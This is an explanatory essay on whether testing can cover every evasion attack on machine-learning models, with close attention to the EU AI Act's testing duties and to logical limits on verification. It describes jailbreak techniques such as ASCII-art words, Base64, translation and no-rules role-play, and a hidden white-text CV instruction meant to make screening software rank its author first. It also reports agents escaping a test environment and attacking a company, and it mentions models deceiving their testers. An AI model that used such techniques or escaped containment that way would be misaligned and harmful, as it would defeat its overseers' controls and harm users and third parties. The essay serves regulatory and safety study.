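# Can testing cover every evasion attack on a machine-learning model?

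## What an evasion attack is and what covering it would mean

An evasion attack is an input that someone builds, at the time of use, to make a trained machine-learning model give an output it should not. The attacker changes only the input, not the model. A spammer who rewords a message until it gets through the filter has carried out an evasion attack, and so has a chatbot user who finds a phrasing that gets past the bot's refusals. Nolte, Rateike and Finck explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. Providers look for such weaknesses by testing. We can ask whether any amount of testing could find every attack and, separately, whether anyone could show that it had.

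Much of the field's vocabulary comes from a taxonomy by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks partly by when the attacker acts. In data poisoning, the attacker adds bad examples to the training data, and the model learns the wrong thing. Evasion happens after training, on a finished model. Model extraction, or model theft, also targets a finished model, but the attacker sends queries to work out the model's architecture or parameters, and the model may answer every query correctly.

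Evasion overlaps somewhat with other kinds of attack. In a backdoor attack, someone poisons the training data so that the model reacts to a particular pattern, then shows it that pattern once it is in use. That last step looks just like evasion. Stealing a model can also make evasion easier, because the attacker can practise on an imitation of the target, and attacks that work on the imitation often work on the original.

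### One digit, one prompt, and some history

In an early image example, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues altered a picture of a handwritten 3. According to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, people still plainly saw a 3, but the classifier reliably answered 7. The method uses the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how much the classifier's score would change if that pixel became slightly lighter or darker. The attacker shifts the pixels a little in the direction that favours the wrong answer, recomputes the gradient, and repeats until the label changes or the alterations reach a limit.

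There are two common ways to write this down. Biggio's group fixed how far the altered input x′ might lie from the original x and looked for the most confident mistake within that distance:

minimise g(x′) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max,

where g is the classifier's score for the correct, "malicious" class and d measures distance. Christian Szegedy and colleagues, working independently in the same year, fixed the mistake and looked for the smallest change δ that would produce it:

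minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = t,

where f is the classifier and t the label the attacker wants. Szegedy's group also coined the term "adversarial example" for an input altered in this way. Biggio's version has a useful by-product for anyone thinking about tests, since the limit d_max marks out a definite region around x, and one can ask whether an attack exists anywhere inside it.

With language models the attacker usually has no such limit. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack on a chatbot that refuses to explain something dangerous. The user draws the forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters, and the chatbot gives the information it would have refused if the word had been in plain English. Other users put the request into Base64 (a standard way of writing data as letters and digits), translate it into a less common language, or ask the model to play a character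 who has no rules. These are jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce what its makers trained it or set it up to refuse. In a prompt injection, the model reads hostile instructions in material such as a web page or an email and follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. This works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy uses "evasion" only for attacks on models that classify or predict, and lists jailbreaks and prompt injections under generative AI. A broader usage counts these as evasion too, with good reason, because in each case the attacker controls some of the input to an already trained model and gets an output the model should not give. For testing, the important difference is that an altered picture must stay close to the original, whereas a jailbreak can be any text. It can also be harder to tell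 whether a generative model's answer is a failure. A classifier that reads a 3 as a 7 is clearly wrong, but someone has to judge whether half a recipe for something dangerous, given with a warning, counts as a failure.

The idea is older than either example. Vassilev and colleagues trace early instances to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988, and then to 2004, when two groups (Dalvi and colleagues, and Lowd and Meek) showed adversarial examples against the linear classifiers in spam filters. Such a filter adds up a weight for each word, so a spammer who can guess which words look innocent can add them to a message until the total drops below the threshold. In 2013, Biggio's and Szegedy's groups each found an efficient general method, and Szegedy's group showed that its method worked on the deep neural networks then transforming image recognition. The literature grew quickly after that,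 and Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,354 papers on adversarial machine learning posted between 2021 and July 2024.

### Threat models, red teams and Dijkstra's remark

Any claim that a model is safe from evasion needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. An attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one, which Biggio and Roli (2017) call error-generic and error-specific evasion in *Wild Patterns*, their ten-year review of the field. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, but according to NIST, recent methods typically fool a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries. Testers often assume a white-box attacker because that is the worst case. The strictest tests also include an adaptive attack, which the tester designs with knowledge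 of the defence.

A test suite made up only of mathematically optimised attacks may omit the methods that real attackers use. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without computing gradients.

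Red teaming is testing in which people or programs play the attacker and search for failures. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to the US military of the 1960s, from which computer security later adopted it. The paper compares six exercises on AI systems and finds that the choice of testers and the time allowed strongly affected which risks were examined. Crowdworkers with limited time kept returning to the kinds of harm that were easiest to produce, so harder ones may have gone entirely untested. In 2025, after a workshop on AI testing, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does.

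The same is true of ordinary software. Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, remarked around 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. A passing test shows only that a program works on one input, and programs have a great many possible inputs. Even a routine that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and testing them all at a billion a second would take nearly 600 years.

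Software testers therefore settle for measuring coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests have run. For a one-line program that returns 100 / (x − 7), a single test with x = 1 passes and gives 100 per cent coverage, but the program still fails at x = 7. Coverage measures how much of the code has run, not which values have been tested. It is even less useful for a neural network, which puts nearly every input through the same arithmetic, so one photograph may run practically all the code.

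### Four meanings of full coverage

Coverage is a share of a set, so "full coverage of evasion attacks" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies the set. The phrase has four relevant readings.

1. **Every possible input.** The tester tries everything the model could receive.
2. **Every known attack type.** The tester works through a catalogue of methods.
3. **Every input in a stated region.** The tester rules out failures among, for instance, all small alterations of a given picture.
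4. **A bound on the failure rate.** The tester shows that inputs drawn at random from a stated distribution make the model fail no more than, say, once in a million.

Trying every input is infeasible for any model of practical interest. Language models, for example, read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰ prompts of exactly 20 tokens, or about 10⁹⁴. Running a billion tests a second for a century would cover only about 3 × 10¹⁸ of them. Testers can't rule out the gibberish prompts in advance, though most prompts are gibberish, because some working attacks look like gibberish too.

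A tester can get to the end of a catalogue, but catalogues go out of date. NIST's March 2025 edition had a short section on agents (AI systems that act through tools such as a web browser) and described security research on them as being in its early stages. Twenty months later, NIST (2026) released a draft successor that centres on attacks against agentic systems and has a new index for them. A tester who has ticked off a type of attack also still knows little about the untested attacks within it. For example, a model that refuses a request written in Base64 may still answer the same request in Morse code. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating AI vulnerabilities that have no known fix as classes and each concrete attack as a separate vulnerability, much as computer security lists kinds of weakness separately from individual flaws.

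A proof can sometimes cover a stated region that is far too large to search. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, because each pixel has one each for red, green and blue. Each value is a whole number from 0 to 255. If every value can change by up to 8 in either direction, which a person would probably overlook, each has 17 possible settings and the image has about 17³⁰⁷², or 10³⁷⁸⁰, variants (slightly fewer if some values start near 0 or 255). That is too many to run the model on, but a proof can deal with them all together, just as algebra can settle a statement about all even numbers without trying each one. Researchers call this kind of guarantee certified robustness.

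However, the guarantee covers only inputs inside the region, and for text it is hard even to define a sensible region. The word drawn in keyboard characters has the same meaning as the word typed normally, but the two prompts have little in common as strings. A region that included every prompt within a few typing errors of the original would exclude the drawing.

A bound on the failure rate is an upper limit on how often the model fails on inputs drawn from a stated distribution. Establishing one does not require finding every attack, and it may be enough for accidental errors. But attackers do not choose inputs at random. They search for failures and reuse them. If the distribution gave every 20-token prompt the same chance, a failure rate of one in a billion would leave about 10⁸⁵ prompts that make the model fail.

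### Certifying, and three claims to keep apart

"Certify" has two meanings, which causes confusion. In mathematics, certifying that a model has no adversarial example in a region means proving it for every input in that region. In law, a certificate is a document about conformity. According to Nolte and colleagues, a system is presumed to conform to the EU's AI Act if its provider follows the harmonised technical standards, once these exist, and a system with a certificate under the EU's Cybersecurity Act counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements as far as the certificate covers them. Product law rarely requires mathematical proof, so a provider could hold all the right documents for a model about which nobody has proved anything. Statistical evidence falls between the two kinds of assurance. It proves nothing about any particular untested input, but it can come with a stated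 strength, such as 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below a given figure.

Three claims also need to be kept separate: that attacks on the model exist, that testing will miss some of them, and that nobody can show that testing missed none. The first can be true without the other two. A filter that reads only 16 bits has 65,536 possible inputs, and some of them may well be attacks. A laptop can test them all in moments, so if somebody can tell a right answer from a wrong one, testing will miss nothing and the testers can prove it from the log. The third claim can also be true without the second. Suppose the testers of a large chatbot have found every attack, by skill or luck. They may still have no way to show it, and from the outside their chatbot looks the same as one with a thousand undiscovered jailbreaks.

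The claims also need different evidence. One working jailbreak proves that attacks exist on that model. An attack found after a clean round of tests shows that the round missed something, though a longer or cleverer round might have caught it. No number of such attacks can prove that certification is impossible, because that claim applies to every method of showing coverage, including untried ones. Proving it takes an argument from logic or from the amount of computation required, and the argument must specify which of the four meanings of coverage it rules out.

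## What the EU AI Act asks of testing

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI models. A system counts as high-risk because of its use. Examples include programs that screen job applications and some AI components in products such as medical devices. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. The strictest rules for these models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the European Commission explains as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day.

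Providers of high-risk systems must test them and make them resilient to attack. Providers of models with systemic risk must carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The main provisions, Articles 9, 15 and 55, set no coverage requirement for either group. How many attacks a provider has to catch depends on how one interprets words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable".

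Some of these duties do not bind anyone yet. The high-risk rules would have applied from 2 August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The dates are now:

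| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Evaluation and adversarial testing of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| Ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of real people without their consent | 2 December 2026 |
| Resilience and testing of systems for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Resilience and testing of high-risk AI in products under the Act's Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

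At first, the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models for breaching their duties under the Act. Its power to do so began on 2 August 2026. The timeline in Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* gives that as the date when the Act's outstanding provisions generally started to apply.

High-risk systems already on the market when their rules take effect are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. One lawful sale before that date is enough to exempt later copies of the same type and model. For example, Article 15 will not apply to recruitment software that went on sale to private firms in early 2027 and has not changed since, even if someone discovers a new evasion attack on it in 2029. Providers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

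### Resilience under Article 15

The official wording of Article 15 of the EU AI Act is on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Paragraph 1 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their lifecycle. Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires them to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and lists backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires them to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities.

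The same altered pixels can come under either paragraph. If a worn sensor adds noise to an X-ray and the software misses a tumour, that is a matter of robustness, but if an attacker adds the same noise, it is a matter of cybersecurity.

Paragraph 5 also requires the technical solutions to include, "where appropriate", measures against inputs designed to make the model err ("adversarial examples or model evasion"), data poisoning, model poisoning, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The measures must "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" such attacks. A provider can respond to an attack only once it has begun, and often only after it has worked, so the duty also covers attacks that get past the first defences. The Commission's non-binding summary at the top of the page mentions only measures "to prevent cyber-attacks", which makes the duty look stricter than it is.

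This wording suits classifiers better than chatbots. A doctored X-ray makes the software err in the ordinary sense. But a jailbroken chatbot may do exactly what its user asked, and a customer using their own account may not be an unauthorised third party. The wording fits prompt injection more easily than jailbreaking. For example, a job applicant might hide an instruction in white text on a white page, telling the screening program to rank their application first. The applicant is allowed to submit a CV but not to instruct the program.

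### Thresholds and residual risk under Article 9

Article 15 contains no test procedure. The testing requirements are among the risk management rules in the European Commission's *Article 9*. Providers must test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, and earlier in development as appropriate, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose.

The provider of the X-ray software, for example, might measure the share of 10,000 altered scans that the software misreads and set a threshold of 1 per cent. If the software misreads 80 scans, it passes, although the provider now has 80 working adversarial examples. A threshold of this kind allows some failures, but setting it in advance stops the provider from picking a convenient figure after seeing the results. Article 9 does not specify a figure or how strong the attack in the test must be, and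 a weaker attack might fool the same software on only five scans.

An attacker could also reuse any one of the 80 scans. Nessler and colleagues' proposal for statistical testing is one attempt to give such thresholds a firmer meaning.

Article 9 also requires the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, to be acceptable, so passing the test is not enough. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A provider can therefore reduce the risk without finding more attacks. For instance, if a radiologist looks at every scan, a misreading by the software is less likely to hurt a patient.

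Article 9 limits which risks the provider must consider. The provider has to identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" of the system's intended use, and evaluate those that may arise from reasonably foreseeable misuse. A jailbreak that has spread widely online is known, and a reworded version of it is surely foreseeable. Lawyers could dispute whether a wholly new kind of attack was foreseeable. The provider must also evaluate other risks found by monitoring the system after it goes on sale, which can include attacks that testing missed.

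The article is also limited to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design and development, or by supplying adequate technical information. This probably still includes attacks that nobody knows how to stop, which are the most worrying ones, because a provider can nearly always warn its customers about a weakness it cannot repair. Without the mention of information, the limit might exclude those attacks.

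The coverage Article 9 requires falls somewhere between a catalogue of known and foreseeable attacks and a bound on the failure rate. A provider does not have to try every input or prove anything about a stated region, though it could presumably offer such a proof as evidence. Some guidance is more demanding than the law. In *Article 15*, the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS includes a checklist that calls for robustness testing to cover "all relevant scenarios". How much testing this involves depends largely on which scenarios are relevant, and the institute classes the item as one that needs judgement in context. A wrong judgement can be expensive, since the checklist puts fines at up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

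### The dispute over "appropriate"

Nolte and colleagues read the word "appropriate" as an acknowledgement that providers cannot foresee or stop every attack. They also find the cybersecurity duty less strict than the robustness duty. A system must be as resilient as possible against accidental errors, but its defences against attackers need only be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. This may be because attackers are usually harder to withstand than accidents, so a duty to be as resilient as possible against them could commit a provider to adding one defence after another with no obvious place to stop.

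Bill Marino, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, was more pessimistic in a 2024 post for the university's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Marino lists Article 15 among the parts of the Act that require something researchers do not yet know how to provide. He writes that adversarial inputs remain an unsolved problem after a decade of study, that jailbreaks persist despite attempts to stop them, and that people keep discovering new attacks, including some that slow a model down.

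The two readings rest on different sentences of paragraph 5. Marino quotes the first, which states without qualification that high-risk systems "shall be resilient" against attackers. Nolte and colleagues rely on the qualifications that come immediately after it.

I
think theirs is the better reading of the law.

Paragraph 1 of Article 15 requires only an appropriate level of cybersecurity, and Article 9 lets a provider sell a system with some residual risk. The Act also provides for measures to respond to and resolve attacks, which would have no purpose if "resilient" meant that no attack ever succeeds.

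Marino's point about the science still matters on this reading, because the meaning of "appropriate" is unclear when no available defence is reliable. It could mean that the provider may sell the system with the best defence available, or that the system should stay off the market until there is a better one. Article 9 suggests that the answer depends on the use. A provider can probably accept an unreliable defence where a successful attack would do little harm, but where one could kill someone, the residual risk may be unacceptable even with the best current defence.

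Another complaint is that the Act's terms are too vague to test. Nolte and colleagues criticise several terms as vague, and Marino notes the lack of agreed technical standards for accuracy and robustness. For example, two providers of X-ray software might each attack 10,000 scans. One lets the attacker change each pixel by up to 2 levels of brightness and finds that 0.5 per cent of attacks succeed. The other allows 8 levels and finds that 30 per cent succeed. The first product might still do worse than the second if both faced the same attack. Article 15 does not specify which limit to use. Its second paragraph requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but does not name cybersecurity.

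Marino also describes a more practical obstacle. Many providers build their systems on another company's model, which they can reach only through an online interface. They cannot inspect its parameters or training data, so they have to test their own product as a black box. The Digital Omnibus helps in some of these cases. When a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must now disclose known limitations and failure modes and give targeted access for testing. It can avoid this by clearly specifying beforehand that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

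### Standards and the presumption of conformity

Technical standards are supposed to turn the Act's general terms into instructions that an engineer can follow. The Commission asks the European standardisation organisations to write them, and Nolte and colleagues discuss its request for the AI Act, M/593. The presumption of conformity takes effect once a reference to a harmonised standard appears in the EU's Official Journal, and it extends only to the requirements that the standard covers. Authorities can still show that a system falls short, but the provider no longer has to prove compliance with those requirements from scratch. The Commission can also issue "common specifications" as another way to comply.

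This gives the people who write the standards a great deal of influence over what coverage means in practice. Suppose a cybersecurity standard listed ten attacks and set a maximum success rate for each. A provider that ran all ten and stayed within the limits would be presumed to comply, even if an eleventh attack worked every time. Marino urges standard-setters not to set requirements that even the best researchers cannot see how to meet. Requirements that are too weak would also do harm, because systems that are easy to attack would be presumed to comply.

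In July 2026 providers were still waiting for standards. The European Union's lawmakers cited the "delayed availability of standards" when they postponed the high-risk rules, and called on the Commission to have supporting measures in place in time for the new dates. According to VDE, a German electrical engineering association, part of one standard, EN 18228, ranks safe design first among ways to reduce risk, followed by protective measures, then information and training for users. VDE says Article 9 has no such ranking, though the article lists measures in much the same order. Under the standard's ranking, a provider that could filter out hidden instructions in CVs should not just warn recruiters about them. The ranking does not specify how many attacks to try or what attack success rate is too high.

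Standards also affect who checks a product. Some EU product laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it has applied harmonised standards. The Omnibus preserves this option for products that contain high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for such systems. A product could then go on sale without anyone outside the company having tried to attack it.

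The Omnibus confirms another route to compliance through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements. A high-risk system that falls under that law and meets certain conditions in it counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. According to the Omnibus's explanatory recitals, this applies only to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers those requirements. A declaration that covers passwords and software updates but not adversarial examples should therefore not be enough.

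### Adversarial testing of general-purpose models

Unlike Article 15, which sets requirements for the system itself, Article 55 mostly sets duties for the provider. *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to identify and mitigate systemic risks. A provider could do all of this conscientiously and still miss a jailbreak, and that alone would not show that it had neglected its duty to test.

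The focus on systemic risk also narrows the search to attacks such as a jailbreak that extracts real help with a biological weapon. A jailbreak that only makes a chatbot swear hardly matters here. The European Commission's *Recital 114* adds that the necessary evaluations should happen particularly before the model first goes on the market, and that the testers may be internal or independent.

Providers must also keep technical documentation. Prighter's *Annex XI* reproduces the list of required contents, which includes the evaluation results, the criteria and metrics, and the method for identifying limitations. Where applicable, the provider must also describe in detail its measures for adversarial testing, such as red teaming. An inspector should be able to see from these records how the provider searched for attacks. The list does not include an estimate of how many attacks the search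 missed.

A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out more detailed expectations. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. The code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that do not sign must show that they comply with the Act in some other way.

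In the safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the provider identifies the systemic risks of its model, analyses each one with the help of model evaluations, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It must complete the full process before the model goes on the market, and run lighter evaluations at trigger points that it defines in advance, such as a given amount of training computation. It must also write scenarios for each risk, in an "appropriate" number and level of detail, a term that Article 15 also uses and that is open to interpretation.

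The chapter often calls for methods that are at least state of the art, except where a simpler method can "conclusively" rule out a systemic risk. This exception concerns risks rather than attacks, so it could apply even to a model that people can jailbreak. If a model contains no useful information about making pathogens, no jailbreak will extract any, and the provider could rule out that risk without knowing how many jailbreaks work.

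To show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, testers have to try hard to bring it out, which researchers call elicitation. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the code's requirements for this. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods, guard against the model deceiving its testers, and match the capabilities of people who might misuse it. Testers might give the model more computing time or extra tools, fine-tune it, or improve their prompts.

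The number of attempts matters too. The institute's comparison of company practice mentions evaluations that report "pass@5", which counts a success if the model succeeds at least once in five tries. If a jailbreak works one time in ten and the tries are independent, a tester who tries it once has a 10 per cent chance of seeing it work. Five tries raise the chance to 41 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵), and a real attacker may make more than five.

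The code allows for safeguards weakening over time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) states that signatories must keep appropriate safety measures in place throughout the model's lifecycle. According to Samwald and colleagues, they must also reassess their safety framework at least every 12 months after a model's release, and sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think it is no longer adequate. One example of such grounds is a safeguard becoming materially less effective, which could well happen if a jailbreak is widely shared.

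Outside testers have a larger role in the code than in the Act. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories must have independent evaluators examine their models, unless they cannot find a qualified one or the model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies. Similarity depends partly on comparable benchmark scores, which are weak evidence that two models are similarly safe against evasion attacks, because models with the same scores may be vulnerable to different jailbreaks.

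A company that has done all the testing in the code cannot assume that it has met the law's requirements. A recital in the Omnibus states that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", and the code itself says that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET, however, writes that the code does offer a presumption of conformity, as a harmonised standard does. Signatories can still use the code to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission considers it adequate for that purpose.

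### A ban that depends on safeguards

The part of the Act that deals most directly with jailbreaks is one of the newest. From 2 December 2026, it prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose, but also a general image generator if such output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" without significant technical modification, and if the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" it and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

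"Reliably prevent" sounds stricter than anything in Article 15, but EU lawmakers softened it in a recital. The recital counts safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The provider has to consider known and reasonably foreseeable misuse, including foreseeable ways around the safeguards. An obvious example would be rewording a request to get past a filter. Retraining a downloaded model to remove its refusals is probably a significant technical modification, which the provider need not have prevented in advance.

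A provider can comply even if some jailbreaks still work, provided that its safeguards make them unlikely enough to succeed and it acts on the ones that come to light. To show that its safeguards do this, the provider has to test them by trying to make the system produce illegal material. For child sexual abuse material, the Act's recitals allow legitimate red teaming to check a system's compliance, where national law provides a defence for it.

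## The argument from logic and from the number of cases

The AI Act tolerates some missed attacks. A separate argument holds that testers would miss some anyway, because no amount of testing could cover every case. Spelda and Stritecky (2025) apply this argument to large language models in *Security practices in AI development*.

Spelda and Stritecky start from the view that policy-makers want guarantees of safety, and give the AI Act and a now rescinded US executive order as examples. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and then use red teaming to find the gaps. But red teaming only samples a model's behaviour. Testers try some prompts, the developer retrains the model on the ones that worked, and the testers try again. Spelda and Stritecky draw on research on ordinary software to argue that testers cannot try everything. Testers therefore have to infer how the model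 will behave in untested cases, which requires an assumption about how its errors are spread over all possible cases. Nobody knows how they are spread. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that testing cannot secure full coverage or support a verifiable guarantee.

The argument's starting point fits EU law only loosely, since the Act does not require a guarantee that tests found every attack. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on the law, though, and a hospital or an insurer might want such a guarantee anyway.

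### Counting the paths

Symons and Horner make the claim about the number of cases in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification* (2019), which builds on their earlier paper *Software Intensive Science* (2014). A path is one route through a program from start to finish. Each two-way "if" statement doubles the number of paths, so k in a row give 2ᵏ. Symons and Horner's example is a program of 1,000 lines with a two-way branch every ten lines, which has 100 branches and 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, paths. Testing them all at one path a second would take about three trillion times the age of the universe.

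A program three times as long has 300 branches and therefore 2³⁰⁰ paths, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A computer that tested a billion paths a second would need about 5 × 10⁶³ times the age of the universe to test them all. Symons and Horner call this growth the "path-complexity catastrophe".

They also point out that even if each test took only as long as light needs to travel a metre, testing the 1,000-line program would take about 10,000 times the age of the universe. Running tests in parallel has limited benefit, because the results have to be combined in one place and some programs, such as large climate simulators, cannot be split into parts that run separately. With 300 branches, even a billion computers working in parallel would need 5 × 10⁵⁴ times the age of the universe.

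These counts are upper limits because they assume that the branches come one after another and that every combination can occur. A chain of 300 "else if" conditions has only 301 paths, and if one condition requires a number to be below 0 and another requires it to be above 10, no number can satisfy both. But running every path may still not be enough, since the one-line program that fails only at x = 7 has a single path.

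### The unknown spread of errors

Scientists often judge many cases from a few. To find out how accurate a thermometer is, they might take 100 readings and apply standard statistics. In *Software Error as a Limit to Inquiry for Finite Agents*, Symons and Horner (2016) argue that this does not work in general except for the smallest programs. A thermometer that is right at 20 and 21 degrees will probably be right at 20.5, but two paths through a program that differ at a single branch can run completely different code. Soak testing, which means watching the program in use for a long time, gives more data, but Symons and Horner (2019) reply that it still exercises only a tiny fraction of the paths.

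Red teaming has a similar problem. If testers try 10,000 prompts on a chatbot and 30 get past its refusals, the success rate of 0.3 per cent applies only to those prompts. The testers chose prompts they thought might work. Later attackers will try different ones, and their success rate could be much higher or lower.

However, Symons and Horner claim only that standard statistics cannot be relied on for all software. This does not imply that such statistics fail for every system. A tester who draws prompts at random from a stated distribution can bound the failure rate on that distribution without knowing where the errors are. Spelda and Stritecky's argument holds if the guarantee must cover every prompt, or the prompts that an unknown attacker will pick.

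### From program paths to neural networks

Strictly counting paths is of little use for understanding a neural network, because nearly every input runs the same code. The analogy works only if something else takes the place of the "if" statement.

In a neural network, the nearest candidate for a branch is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a common component that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For any given input, each unit is either on or off. If 300 units each respond to a different pixel, all 2³⁰⁰ combinations can occur, as many as there are paths through a program with 300 independent two-way branches. The number is much smaller when the network has few inputs. A layer of 300 units that takes only two numbers as input has at most 45,151 combinations, because the inputs form a plane, a straight line separates those that turn a given unit on from those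 that turn it off, and 300 lines divide a plane into at most 45,151 regions.

These pieces are also easier to handle than program paths. If a network has only ReLUs between its layers, its output within one piece is a linear formula, and a tester can use algebra to find the worst input in that piece without trying every input in it. Many language models use smooth functions instead of ReLUs, so they have no clear on-off patterns to count.

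The analogy works better for agents. An agent that picks one of two tools at each of 300 steps has 2³⁰⁰ possible runs, and a bad early choice can affect every later step.

For a chatbot, though, the number of possible inputs is enough to show that Spelda and Stritecky are right that testers cannot run every case, whether or not a network resembles a branching program. There are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens, which is more than the number of paths through 300 branches, and real prompts can be thousands of times longer.

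It is less clear how much one test of a network reveals about the next case. Networks usually treat similar inputs alike, or they would be useless on new data. In that respect they are more like thermometers than branching programs. But Biggio's group altered a handwritten 3 so that a classifier labelled it a 7, though to people it looked almost the same. A correct answer on one picture therefore doesn't guarantee correct answers on similar ones.

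### One failure against any number of passes

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, put Dijkstra's remark about testing into logical form. Let Viol(P, x, s) mean that program P, given input x, breaks its safety rule within s steps. Anyone can settle a statement of this kind by running P on x for s steps. The two claims of interest are then:

- **P is unsafe:** there are some x and s for which Viol(P, x, s) is true.
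- **P is safe:** for every x and every s, Viol(P, x, s) is false.

Logicians call the claim that P is unsafe a Σ₁ statement and the claim that it is safe a Π₁ statement. A working attack proves that P is unsafe by supplying the x and the s, but a passed test rules out only one pair of x and s.

The difference holds even when the number of possible inputs is small. Someone who has tried 65,535 of the 65,536 possible inputs to a 16-bit filter without finding an attack has not proved the filter safe, because the last input could be an attack. Tests can prove more if the tester knows something about the program's structure. For example, if the tester can easily prove from the code that the program turns capitals into small letters before doing anything else, one test of a message covers every way of capitalising it.

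Chatbots complicate this argument in two ways. First, they usually pick their words partly at random, so a prompt that fails today may work tomorrow. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) therefore treats the output as a function of the prompt and a random seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices. A complete test would then have to cover every pair of prompt and seed. Second, a program has to be able to check Viol. If people disagree about whether half a dangerous recipe breaks the rule, one test does not cleanly refute the claim of safety either.

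Kang and Kim prove that even a very good AI red-teamer does not, in general, overcome the asymmetry. Their proof covers any automated tester that proposes attacks, tries them, and stops after a number of attempts it can compute in advance. Under mild assumptions about the safety rule, such a tester will report "no violation found" for infinitely many unsafe programs, however clever its proposals are. A better tester finds more attacks within its limit on attempts, but its failure to find one never proves that a program is safe.

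Their example is a breach in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents chained previously unknown vulnerabilities.

The theorem concerns one method applied to all programs, and Kang and Kim stress that a particular program can still be proved safe. The usual approach is to find a property that holds when the program starts, that every step preserves, and that rules out a violation. Checking these three conditions takes finite work and covers every run. The result still depends on a sound proof checker, consistent axioms, an adequate definition of safety, and a deployed system that matches the one in the proof. For a chatbot, the definition may well be the hardest of these to get right.

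### Vassilev's theorem

Apostol Vassilev, first author on NIST's taxonomy of attacks, has published a result that looks much stronger. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published Vassilev's article in May 2026, and NIST announced the result in June as a mathematical proof that "there will always be a way" to get an AI system to ignore its rules.

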